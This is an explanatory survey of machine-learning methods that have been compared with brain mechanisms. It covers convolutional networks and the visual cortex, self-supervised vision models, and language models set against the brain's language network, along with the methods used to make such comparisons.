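# Machine learning methods that turned out to resemble brain mechanisms, and whether AI needs neuroscience

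## What it means for a machine-learning method to resemble the brain

In machine learning, programs improve by working through examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. The most successful products of machine learning are artificial neural networks, which consist of many connected numerical units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Engineers build these networks mostly by trial and error, keeping whatever improves the results. Several times, though, someone has examined a finished network, or the mathematics of a method, and recognised something neuroscientists had already described in the brain. Researchers have reported such counterparts for networks that recognise photographs, predict the next word, or track their own position in a room, and for a rule for learning from reward.

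Some people conclude from these cases that AI may not have to wait for neuroscience. Engineers looking for what works keep finding what the brain uses, so they could build a machine that works like a brain before anyone has finished explaining the brain. But a reader could accept every reported resemblance and still doubt that engineers will find the parts of the brain that no method has matched yet this way.

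Convergent evolution occurs when separate lineages independently evolve similar traits. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, each evolved an eye with a lens and a retina, though their common ancestor had no such eye. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) applies the term to neural networks and brains. The term fits only if nobody copied one system from the other, which is harder to establish for neural networks than for octopuses. There is also no agreed explanation for why this convergence happens. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), published by Meta, describes the exact factors behind the similarity as "poorly understood".

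### The artificial neuron, gradient descent and attention

An artificial neuron takes in some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here b is a constant offset and f is usually a simple rule, such as "replace a negative sum by zero". A weight corresponds to a synapse, the junction at which one nerve cell influences another. Neurons arranged in layers, with the outputs of each layer feeding the next, make up a network. The idea goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as all-or-none logic devices. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 added weights that changed according to whether the machine's predictions were right. This now looks like a poor description of biology. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, the historian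 of science Matthew Cobb calls the McCulloch–Pitts framework "complete rubbish". According to the article, matching the complexity of one biological neuron takes five to eight layers of artificial ones.

Training means choosing the weights. The engineer first chooses an objective, the quantity that training tries to improve, which is often an error to minimize. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) start with the most naive method, which they call "twiddling". It changes one weight slightly, keeps the change if the error falls, and moves on to the next weight. This works, but it is slow because a large network has billions of weights and must be run again after each change. Changing all the weights at once is no faster, because the effect of each weight is hard to separate from the others using a single error score.

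Gradient descent replaces the trial with calculus. For every weight w it takes the slope of the error L with respect to that weight and makes a small step downhill:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Backpropagation is the procedure that works out all these slopes in one backward pass through the layers. Later engineers added refinements such as momentum and better starting weights, and Marblestone and colleagues see "little obvious connection to neuroscience" in any of these developments.

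Attention, the operation at the centre of today's language models, came out of machine translation. Early translation networks read a sentence, compressed it into a single list of numbers of fixed length, and produced the translation from that list, so long sentences suffered. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, let the network go back to the source sentence before each output word and take a weighted average over all its positions, with fresh weights each time. Vaswani and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, then built a whole network, the transformer, around the operation, and gave it this form:

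Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers with one row per position in the text. The network makes each table by multiplying its current description of the words by a table of learned weights. Each row of Q is a query, which roughly describes the information relevant to a position. Each row of K is a key, which describes the information available at a position, and each row of V is a value, which contains the information itself. The product QKᵀ (the superscript T means that K's rows become columns) gives a score for every pair of query and key. Scores grow roughly with the square root of d, the length of a query or key, if the entries are independent, and dividing by √d cancels that growth. Softmax turns the scores for one query into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.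 For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for each query is the average of the values, weighted by these numbers.

That derivation does not refer to neurons. *Making sense of transformer success* finds no specific mechanism in the transformer that was designed with the brain's language processing in mind, though artificial neurons in general were inspired by biological ones.

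Four brain structures matter most here. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, handles perception, language and planning. The hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, forms memories of events and contains cells that track where an animal is. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, tunes the timing and accuracy of movement and holds most of the brain's neurons. The basal ganglia, clusters of cells beneath the cortex, help the brain learn from reward and select one decision while suppressing others.

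### Four things that can match

"Resembles the brain" can mean at least four things about a network:

- its objective, the quantity that training tries to improve, such as accuracy in predicting the next word;
- its architecture, the fixed wiring plan, as opposed to the connection strengths that it learns;
- its learning rule, the procedure that changes connection strengths in the light of experience;
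- its representation, the pattern of activity with which it encodes an input.

A machine-learning method can resemble the brain in some respects and not in others. Marblestone and colleagues propose three separate hypotheses about the brain: that it optimises objectives, that these objectives differ between areas and change as a child develops, and that the optimising happens inside an architecture laid out in advance. Someone could accept that the brain optimises objectives and still think that it has no equivalent of backpropagation.

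The list roughly fits an older scheme. In *Vision* (1982), David Marr proposed explaining any information-processing device at three levels, and used a cash register as an example. At the computational level, the register adds, because addition is the right way to combine prices. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in some notation and follows a series of steps, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. At the implementation level, it is made of cogs or transistors. Two registers can both add even if they use different notations and different parts.

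A shared objective is a match at Marr's computational level, and a shared representation is a match at the algorithmic level, because an algorithm works on data in a particular format. Learning rules are also algorithmic, though their task is to change the network rather than, say, to recognise a face. Architecture belongs to both the algorithmic and implementation levels, because the connections between parts are physical wiring and also limit which algorithms the network can learn. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) gives an example from tasks that require memory for arbitrary sequences. Networks with feedback loops learn to hold each item in its own slot, as the prefrontal cortex seems to. With an external memory attached, the same kind of network learns to track its position in the sequence, much as the hippocampal region tracks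 position in space.

There is real disagreement about how much a mismatch at the bottom level matters. Quanta lists many differences, including that real neurons come in many types, use many chemical messengers, and signal by their firing rate as well as by firing or staying silent. Whittington and Dorrell argue that most such details implement whatever algorithm the brain runs, as the chemistry of silicon does for any program, and that only a few constrain which algorithm it runs. The main constraints they propose are that firing rates cannot go below zero and that energy is scarce. If they are right, a network without ion channels or glia could still end up with the brain's algorithm. They admit that the thesis is "a long way from substantiated", especially for vision, where nobody knows the underlying algorithm.

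### How researchers compare a network with a brain

The usual comparison starts by showing the same pictures or sentences to a person (or an animal) and to a network. For the person, researchers record activity, often with functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. For the network, they read off the numbers in one layer. They then fit a linear map, meaning a weighted sum of the network's units that best predicts each voxel, on part of the stimuli. The common method is ridge regression, which chooses the weights β to minimise

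‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²

where y is the recorded response, X holds the network's activity for each stimulus, and λ penalises large weights so that the fit does not chase noise. The map then has to predict responses to stimuli left out of the fitting, and the correlation between prediction and recording is the brain score. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018), in *Brain-Score*, used scores of this sort to ask which object-recognition network was the most brain-like.

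Representational similarity analysis compares a network with the brain without fitting a map between them. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) sets out the steps. For every pair of stimuli, researchers compute how different the two activity patterns are in a brain region, for example as 1 minus their correlation, and enter the results in a table. They make the same table for a layer of the network, then correlate the two tables, preferably by rank so that the result doesn't depend on the units of measurement. The tables agree if, for example, a cat and a dog produce similar patterns in both systems while a cat and a hammer produce different ones. With this method, researchers don't have to decide which artificial unit corresponds to which voxel, as *Representational geometry* explains.

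Recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would fall short of a correlation of 1. The noise ceiling is the best score that any model could reach with the data in hand. For similarity analysis, Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound on it. The upper bound correlates each person's table with the average of everyone's, which gives too high a figure because the average includes that person. The lower bound leaves that person out of the average and gives too low a figure. A model that scores below the ceiling misses some structure that a better model could explain, but if the ceiling is low, reaching it may only show that the experiment needs better data.

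Dividing a result by the ceiling changes how it reads. *The neural architecture of language* (2021) reported that the best transformers predicted "nearly 100% of explainable variance" in responses to sentences, where "explainable" means relative to the ceiling. Raw correlations in this field can be quite small.

A less expected problem is that a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, already scores well above zero. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 small language models on either children's stories in English or computer code (Python, C, assembly and machine code) and compared them with identical models that had never had any training. The scores are raw correlations, averaged over layers:

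| Recordings | Untrained | Trained on code | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira-243 (MRI, reading) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute2024 (MRI, reading) | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank2014 (MRI, listening to stories) | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko2016 (electrodes on the cortex) | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

The untrained model scores about half as high as the English model on the first set of recordings, and slightly higher than the English model on the last. Pasquiou et al. reported in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal* that training improved brain scores by around 50% on average, which would put the untrained models' scores at about two thirds of the trained models' scores.

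The reason is that a model contains a lot even before training. Parra lists a scheme for cutting text into pieces, information about word order, attention over earlier words, thousands of random but varied features, and a linear map that the experimenter has fitted to the brain data. EPFL's *New preprint* (2024) narrows the list to cutting text into pieces and pooling information across them. Trivial features also get significant scores with sound, because loudness and the onset of a noise drive large parts of the brain. However, *Inductive biases, pretraining and fine-tuning jointly account for brain responses to speech* (2021) found that random networks predicted responses to speech better than a simple frequency analysis did. That improvement comes from the networks' architecture. The contribution of learning is the further gain of a trained network over a matched untrained one, which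 can't be determined from the trained network's score alone.

Similarity analysis doesn't involve fitting a model, so it avoids some of these problems, but it has others. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, Leutenegger (2026) re-examined his earlier finding that an untrained network matched V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than a trained one. He ran 28 versions of the analysis on one data set of three people. The untrained network matched V1 better in 5 and worse in 9, and the other 14 were inconclusive. Much of its original advantage came from not removing a pattern of voxel activity common to every picture. With ridge regression, the trained network always did better than the untrained one, but a baseline that recorded only brightness and contrast beat both. This is one preprint by one researcher, but the fact that it contradicts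 his own published claim makes it more credible.

### Three questions for every case

Inventors of machine-learning methods drew on knowledge of the brain to varying degrees. Rosenblatt's perceptron drew on the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that use strengthens neural pathways, and image-recognition networks drew partly on experiments on the visual cortex of cats. According to Quanta Magazine, backpropagation "wasn't directly based in neuroscience", and attention seems even more independent of it. If inventors deliberately copied a brain mechanism, the resemblance is not evidence that engineers find the brain's solutions unaided.

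A method may match the brain at one of the four levels without matching it at the others. Brain scores and similarity analysis both measure representation, but researchers often infer a shared objective from them. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, dispute that inference for language. They found that, within a language model, the representations best at predicting future words were worse models of the brain than other representations. A good score also doesn't show that single units behave like single neurons, because a linear map can mix units freely. Matching the tuning of individual cells is a stricter test.

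A match between a machine-learning method and a brain mechanism carries more weight if it was predicted in advance, because a prediction can fail. The brain has so many mechanisms, and machine learning so many methods, that anyone who searches long enough will find a pair that look alike. Parra's study includes an example of a failed prediction. If abstract structure learned from code made language models brain-like, the models trained on Python should have scored highest, followed by C, assembly and machine code. That order appeared in none of the 60 layer-by-layer comparisons.

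## Image recognition networks and the visual cortex

The best-studied comparison between networks and brains is in recognising objects in pictures. In primates, this ability depends on the ventral stream, a chain of areas running from the back of the brain into the temporal lobe. The first area, V1, responds to local features such as edges. V2 and V4 respond to more complex features, and activity in the last area, the inferotemporal cortex (IT), is enough to tell a car from a chair at many sizes, positions and angles. Image recognition networks also work in stages, and their early layers tend to match early areas while their late layers match late ones. Some of this resemblance exists because designers based the networks' architecture on research on V1.

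### What convolutional networks owe to neuroscience

Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats. Cells they called simple responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place, while cells they called complex responded to such an edge anywhere within a small region. They proposed that a complex cell combines input from several simple cells that prefer the same angle in slightly different places. Later models of biological vision assumed that higher areas repeat this step, and *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) traces the ideas behind today's recognition networks to this work.

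Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, published in 1980, turned the proposal into a working network. It alternated layers of feature detectors with layers that tolerated small shifts. Convolutional networks kept that plan, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained them with backpropagation at the end of the 1980s. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position:

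y(i, j) = f( Σ w(u, v) · x(i + u, j + v) + b )

Here x is the image, w is the filter, and the sum runs over the filter's rows u and columns v. A filter with positive weights on its left and negative weights on its right gives a large output wherever the image goes from bright to dark. A pooling step then keeps, for example, only the largest output in each small neighbourhood, so an edge can move by a pixel or two without changing the result.

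Engineers borrowed the layers, local filters and pooling from neuroscience, but training sets the weights, and it normally uses no brain recordings.

### Edge detectors

Many V1 neurons respond to a pattern that a Gabor function describes well:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + φ)

The coordinates x′ and y′ are x and y rotated to the neuron's preferred angle. The cosine makes parallel light and dark stripes with spacing λ and offset φ. The exponential fades the stripes out away from the centre, where σ sets the distance over which they fade and γ sets the shape of the fade. The result is a small patch with a few bars, and a neuron with these weights responds most to an edge or line at the same angle as the bars.

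In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed a reason for this pattern, called sparse coding. They described each small patch I of a natural photograph as a sum of basic patterns φᵢ, each multiplied by an activity aᵢ, and looked for the patterns that minimised

Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + β Σ S(aᵢ)

The first part is the error in reconstructing the patch. The second is a penalty S on activity, scaled by β, that keeps all but a few patterns inactive at a time. The learned patterns were small, oriented and striped, much like Gabor functions. Natural scenes are full of contours, and one edge-shaped pattern can describe a piece of contour that would otherwise take many dots. But Olshausen and Field were trying to explain V1, so their method isn't an independent discovery.

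AlexNet is a better example. This convolutional network won the 2012 competition on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. It was trained to name the category, with no reference to V1 or to sparseness, yet many filters in its first layer became Gabor-like. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that hard tasks leave few possible solutions. They call this result "especially striking" because the only training signal was the error at the network's output. The resemblance also holds between single units and single neurons. It doesn't identify the brain's objective, though, since sparse coding and training on labelled photographs lead to similar filters. The statistics of natural images probably explain much of the agreement.

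### Recognition accuracy and the fit to IT

*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) moved the comparison to the other end of the ventral stream. The researchers recorded from 168 sites in IT in two macaques while the animals looked at 5,760 images. Each image showed a computer-rendered object, such as a face, boat or chair, on an unrelated background, and the objects varied widely in position, size and pose. The researchers then ran thousands of convolutional networks on the same images. For each network, they measured how accurately a simple classifier could identify the object's category from the top layer, and how well a fitted linear map from that layer predicted the responses at each IT site.

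The networks differed in 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the size of the region each unit took input from. Among about 2,000 networks with random settings, accuracy correlated at 0.55 with how well the network predicted IT responses. Among 2,000 more from an automatic search for accurate networks, the correlation was 0.78, although the search used no neural data. The best of these predicted IT responses as well as networks that a separate search had selected for doing so. The filter weights in this part of the study were random within chosen limits, so the correlation first appeared among networks that had not learned their filters.

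Yamins and colleagues then combined deeper networks into a larger one and tuned it on objects and backgrounds that were not in the test. This network recognised objects about as well as people did. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and the layer below predicted 51.7% in V4. A hypothetical model given every object's category predicted IT less well and V4 almost not at all, so the match reflected more than a shared ability to categorise objects. But every candidate network had the ventral stream's general wiring plan, and Yamins and colleagues conclude that accuracy and wiring together produced the match.

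Whether a network's layers line up in order with the brain's visual areas seems to depend on training as well as wiring. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, V4 matched a higher layer than V1 did in most trained networks, but both areas matched the same layer in an untrained network with the same architecture and in networks trained on a few simpler tasks, such as detecting edges. Networks can also fit brain responses well without a brain-like order. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks directly on human MRI responses from V1 to V4, and the resulting representations were not always hierarchical.

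### Learning without labels

A monkey learns to see without anyone naming a million pictures for it, which makes labelled training an odd model of the visual cortex. Self-supervised learning removes the labels, and in vision its best-known form is contrastive learning. The SimCLR method makes two distorted versions of each picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. The network turns every version into a list of numbers z. Training then pulls the two versions of one picture together and pushes other pictures away, by minimising

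L = −log [ exp(s(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ exp(s(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here zᵢ and zⱼ come from the same picture, s measures their similarity on a scale from −1 to 1, and the sum runs over every other version k in the batch, including j. The constant τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. If τ is 0.5, the similarity between zᵢ and zⱼ is 0.9, and two other versions each have a similarity of 0.1 to zᵢ, then the fraction is about 0.71 and the loss about 0.34. The loss falls towards zero as the network learns to match versions of the same picture. To do this, it has to ignore changes in crop and colour and keep whatever distinguishes one picture from another. The training targets come from the pictures themselves, just as they come from the text in next-word prediction.

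In 2021 Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues reported that the best contrastive networks predicted responses along the monkey ventral stream about as well as networks trained with labels. Talia Konkle and George Alvarez reported a similar result for human MRI in 2022. Gokce and Schrimpf made the comparison under controlled conditions in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024). They found that networks trained with labels, with SimCLR and with another self-supervised method all ended up fitting the brain about equally well.

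This makes the resemblance more biologically plausible, because it no longer depends on a kind of instruction that animals don't get. It also makes the brain's objective harder to infer. Yamins and colleagues had taken their results to suggest that selection for object recognition shaped the visual cortex, but if several objectives produce equally good fits, the fit can't show which one the cortex follows.

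### What makes a vision network brain-like

Most comparisons use finished networks that differ in size, data and objective all at once. Meta's *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* instead trained eight versions of one network, DINOv3, from scratch. DINOv3 is self-supervised. It mainly learns by training one copy of the network to give the same output for different crops of a picture as a second, slowly changing copy does, without contrasting different pictures. It is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and applies attention across them, so it has much less of the neuroscience-inspired wiring of convolutional networks.

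The researchers compared these networks with 7-tesla MRI recordings of eight people and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of four. MEG measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces and shows the timing of that activity far more precisely than MRI. The brain scores below are small because they are raw correlations averaged over all voxels. The best single voxel scored 0.45.

| What varied | Networks | Average brain score |
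|---|---|---|
| Training length | One network with 7 billion parameters, before and after training | Rose from 0.03 to 0.09 |
| Model size | Four networks, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters | Rose from 0.096 to 0.107 |
| Image type | Three networks with 300 million parameters, each trained on 10 million images | Highest for everyday photographs, lower for satellite images and microscope images of cells |

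Training made by far the largest difference, tripling the network's score. Using roughly fifty times as many parameters raised the average by only about 11%, mostly in higher areas such as the prefrontal cortex and hardly at all in V1 and V2. The largest network's 0.09 is lower than the smallest network's 0.096, so the averages in the first two rows are probably not directly comparable. Training on satellite or cell images also improved the match, which suggests that some useful visual features occur in almost any image, but everyday photographs did better in most regions, even in V1. The study varied image type at only one model size, so it can't show whether image type matters as much for larger networks.

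Two further scores measure whether the network's layers follow the same order as the brain's responses. The spatial score, which measures whether regions farther from V1 match later layers, reached about 0.4. The temporal score measures whether later layers match later brain responses. The paper gives it as 0.96 in the text and 0.84 in a figure caption, both high. Before training, both scores were negative because the deepest layers of the random network best predicted the earliest and simplest responses. The brain-like order therefore came from learning rather than from stacking layers.

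Different parts of the match also appeared at different times. The temporal score reached half its final value after about 0.7% of training, the average brain score after 2% and the spatial score after 4%, or some 1.6 billion images. Early visual areas reached half their final fit first and prefrontal areas last. Across regions, the time to half fit correlated with distance from V1 (0.91), how much the region expands between infancy and adulthood (0.88), its thickness (0.77) and how slowly its activity changes (0.71). It was shorter in regions with more myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres (−0.85).

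These correlations come from at most 15 regions, and all the properties tend to change together between sensory and higher areas. They may therefore amount to a single finding, that the network learns simple features before complex ones and that the areas of the cortex follow a similar order. The brain recordings came only from adults, so the parallel with a child's development is still indirect.

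### Monkeys and networks learning the same objects

Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026), in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, compared brains and networks after both had learned the same task. They trained three macaques to tell apart eight objects, including an elephant, a car and a chair, using 800 images. They then recorded from IT in these animals and in three untrained ones. In the trained group, the typical recording site was 63% more selective for particular objects. Responses to different views of the same object formed tighter groups, and a linear classifier could identify the object from them more accurately. But the untrained animals' IT already contained enough information to do the task, so most of the learning must have happened elsewhere in the brain.

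The researchers took networks that already recognised objects and fine-tuned 660 versions on the same 800 images. Of these, 208 performed about as well as the monkeys on new images. For each of the 208, the researchers checked whether the layer that best matched untrained IT had changed as much as IT had on three measures. Selectivity matched in 80% of the networks, the grouping of objects in 61% and the readability of identity in 36%. Only 59 networks matched on all three.

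With so many networks, some were likely to match by chance or by selection, but a further test makes this less of a worry. The trained monkeys' IT also held more information about an object's position and size, which they hadn't been trained to report, but no more information about its rotation. The 59 networks predicted this pattern better than the others, even though the researchers hadn't used it to choose them.

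The study supports a match in how representations change, but leaves open which learning rule changes them in the brain. All the networks learned by gradient descent, which researchers generally consider implausible as a direct model of learning in the brain, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' account of the work. In one attempt at more realistic training, networks received the same kind of feedback as the monkeys, a choice between two objects. Their errors from image to image were less monkey-like than those of networks with ordinary training.

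### More accurate networks, worse fits

The 2014 correlation suggested that engineers could get better models of the brain simply by improving accuracy. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite among newer networks. Across 135 of them, the fit to IT recordings from two monkeys fell as ImageNet accuracy rose. Self-supervision did not help, and neither did training networks to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. The recordings covered only 14 images per monkey and came from regions that respond strongly to faces, but three other IT data sets with different images showed the same trend.

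*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that, on the public Brain-Score benchmark, networks' fit to inferior temporal cortex (IT) improved until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then declined as accuracy rose further. At the peak, networks explained roughly half the neural variance. EVA-02, a 2023 network that surpassed people on a version of ImageNet, fitted IT no better than a small network from 2019.

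One reason may be that the newer networks rely on different parts of the picture. In the 2023 study, IT neurons responded strongly to faces, objects and things that tend to appear near faces, while the best-fitting units of the most accurate networks often responded to the background. Linsley's group had asked people to mark the parts of a picture they found useful for recognising the object. They then trained six networks with an extra penalty for relying on other parts. These networks kept an ordinary architecture, and as a group they predicted IT significantly better than the best of the others. This suggests that the problem lies more in the training than the architecture. But the improvement came from adding data about human vision, which is awkward for the claim that engineers find the brain's solutions unaided.

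Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau, not a decline. They trained more than 600 networks from scratch under similar conditions, and compared them with recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT and with the mistakes that primates make when recognising objects. With C as the amount of computing in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, and 1 as the best possible score, the fitted curves were

brain fit = 0.48 − 0.55 · C^(−0.16)

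behavioural fit = 1 − 1.4 · C^(−0.06)

The first curve never gets past 0.48, however much computing is used. The second has no such limit below 1, but it rises very slowly. Halving the remaining gap would take about 100,000 times as much computing, far more than the researchers tested. So a network's mistakes can keep becoming more like those of primates after its fit to their neurons stops improving.

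In the same experiments, convolutional networks matched the brain fairly well before any training, while vision transformers started with a worse match and needed more data. With enough training, both leveled off at about the same match. The convolutional architecture, which came from neuroscience, therefore helped networks reach that level sooner but did not raise it.

Linsley and colleagues found a decline and Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau, possibly because they tested different networks. Linsley and colleagues compared published networks with very different training, some of it on huge collections of internet images, while Gokce and Schrimpf used smaller data sets and uniform methods. DINOv3's small gains with size are also compatible with a plateau, since they came mostly from higher areas that the monkey recordings did not cover. None of these studies supports the idea that networks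 will keep matching IT better as they become more accurate.

### Metamers and the dispute over brain scores

Brain scores can also miss differences, because they only test the pictures that experimenters show. Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but produce the same response, such as two mixtures of wavelengths that look like the same yellow to a person. In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues made metamers for neural networks. They started from noise and adjusted it until a chosen layer responded almost exactly as it did to a natural picture. The network classified the two alike, but people often could not recognise the artificial picture, especially when the chosen layer was a late one. The networks had learned to ignore differences that people notice. Training for robustness made the metamers easier to recognise but did not remove the problem, and in 2025 Linsley and colleagues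 still listed metamers among the aspects of perception that networks have difficulty reproducing.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a broader objection in 2022. In ordinary photographs an object's shape, texture and background tend to go together, so a network that relies on texture could predict activity in a brain that relies on shape. They argued that researchers should instead test networks with experiments that change one feature at a time, as psychologists do, and that networks do badly on many of these.

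James DiCarlo and colleagues replied that the psychological findings should be turned into standard tests that any model could take. Tal Golan and colleagues replied that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of one network counts against that network and not against the whole approach. Linsley's networks support Golan's reply, since ordinary architectures came closer to IT once their training changed. But Golan and colleagues were defending networks as a tool for neuroscientists looking for a better model, which can be useful even if the networks that engineers build for accuracy become less like the brain.

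## Language models and the brain's language areas

People understand speech and text mostly with the language network, a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left side. These areas respond to both spoken and written sentences, but much less to arithmetic or music. The architecture of language models owes less to neuroscience than that of convolutional networks, so language models are a better test of whether engineers can find the brain's solutions unaided. Still, *Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Language* traces language models back to parallel distributed processing, an account of the brain in which many simple units work at the same time.

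### Next-word prediction and predictive coding

Engineers train a language model to assign a probability to every word that could come next in a text. (In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The objective is to minimise the average surprisal:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of words and p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. With natural logarithms, a word given a probability of 0.82 has a surprisal of about 0.2, and a word given 0.01 has a surprisal of about 4.6. Almost any writing can serve as training data. Antonello and Huth point out that predicting words well also requires knowing many other things, such as parts of speech, the topic, and who a pronoun refers to. This is why engineers can adapt these models to so many other tasks.

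Neuroscientists already had a theory in which the cortex predicts its input, called predictive coding. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard gave it an influential form in 1999, for vision. In their model, a higher area sends down a prediction of the activity in the area below, and the lower area sends back only the part that the prediction missed. In simplified form:

e = x − U r

r ← r + k Uᵀ e

The lower area's activity is x, the higher area's activity is r, and U holds the connection weights that turn r into a prediction. The error is e, and k sets the size of each adjustment. The higher area keeps adjusting r until its prediction fits x. The error also changes U over a longer time, so the system learns what to predict. After training on natural images, some of the model's error units responded strongly to a short bar but weakly to a longer one, as some cells in V1 do. Lines in natural scenes usually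 continue, so the higher area predicts the long bar better and less error remains.

*A neuro-cognitive model of comprehension based on prediction and unification* describes how the theory extends to language. Sounds are at the bottom of the hierarchy, meaning is at the top, and syllables, words and phrases lie between them. Each level predicts the one below. This is quite different from what a language model does:

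| | Language model | Predictive coding |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | The next word | Activity at the level below |
| Where errors arise | At the output | At every level |
| What errors do | Change the weights during training | Correct the current interpretation, and change the connections over time |

A trained language model can process text without computing prediction errors, and its later layers send nothing back to its earlier ones. So the brain could share the language model's objective without having the circuits that Rao and Ballard proposed. People could also anticipate words even if they didn't learn language by predicting them.

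The older evidence that the brain predicts words comes from its responses after a word appears. About 400 milliseconds after an unexpected word, electrodes on the scalp pick up a larger signal, called the N400. Surprisal from language models accounts for many N400 results, but *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400* describes cases where surprisal predicts too large or too small an effect, including some grammatical errors. A larger N400 also doesn't show that the brain made a prediction, because an unexpected word may just be harder to fit into the sentence once it has arrived.

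### Whether better predictors fit the brain better

*The neural architecture of language* made the best-known case that language models and the brain share an objective, predicting the next word. The researchers compared 43 language models, from simple word vectors to transformers, with brain recordings from people reading and listening. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to match the recordings better. Accuracy on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, showed no such link. The researchers concluded that predictive processing "fundamentally shapes" language comprehension, though they also found that a model's architecture contributed substantially to the match.

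Antonello and Huth reproduced the correlation and showed that it proves little. They took 97 representations from language models, translation systems and programs that label parts of speech. For each one, they fitted a linear map to MRI recordings of five people who had each listened to about five hours of podcasts. Brain score correlated at 0.847 with how well a representation predicted the next word. It correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.864, with how well a representation could be used to reconstruct the others, a measure of how much general linguistic information the representation contains. It also correlated at 0.780 with how well a representation could reconstruct the inner activity of an English-to-German translation system. None of the five people spoke fluent German, so translation into German clearly wasn't their brains' objective. Antonello and Huth think next-word prediction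 is one of many tasks that produce generally useful features, and that these features explain the match.

They also compared layers within GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Prediction accuracy rose almost all the way to the last layer, while brain scores peaked 60% to 80% of the way through and then fell sharply. In the smaller version of GPT-2, the twelfth and last layer explained no significant brain activity beyond what the ninth explained.

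This is weaker evidence against a shared objective than it seems, because the last layer has to turn everything the model has computed into scores for particular tokens. A brain that anticipates meanings, or that used prediction only to learn, might have no equivalent of that layer. Antonello and Huth accept that this is plausible, but they object that a theory this loose is hard to prove wrong. They claim to have refuted only the argument that brain scores support predictive coding, not predictive coding itself.

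More recent evidence also counts against prediction as the explanation. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) covers people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. In all three languages, transformers predicted activity in the language areas and well beyond them. But the rise and fall of brain scores across layers followed neither surprisal nor how compactly each layer represented the text. The researchers suggest much of the match may come from stable word meanings that people and models both represent. That would still be a match in representation, but it would be little evidence about the role of the training objective.

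### Activity before a word begins

A more direct test is to look for signs of a word in the brain before the person hears it. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) first asked 50 people to go through the transcript of a 30-minute podcast and guess each of its 5,113 words from the ten before it. On average, people guessed correctly 28% of the time, whereas always guessing "the" would have been right 6% of the time. The words that people predicted well were mostly the ones that GPT-2 predicted well (a correlation of 0.79). The correlation was 0.46 when GPT-2 was given only the two previous words.

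Nine people with epilepsy then listened to the podcast with electrodes on the surface of their brains, and were not asked to guess anything. The researchers represented each word by a static vector, a list of numbers that summarises which words it usually appears near. They fitted a linear map from these vectors to the activity at 160 electrode sites in the left hemisphere, at many moments before and after each word began. The vector of the coming word predicted activity better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the word started. When GPT-2 guessed wrongly, activity before the word matched the wrong guess, and activity afterwards matched the word people heard. Activity before a word was also higher when GPT-2 was more confident, and activity about 400 milliseconds after it was higher when the word was more surprising.

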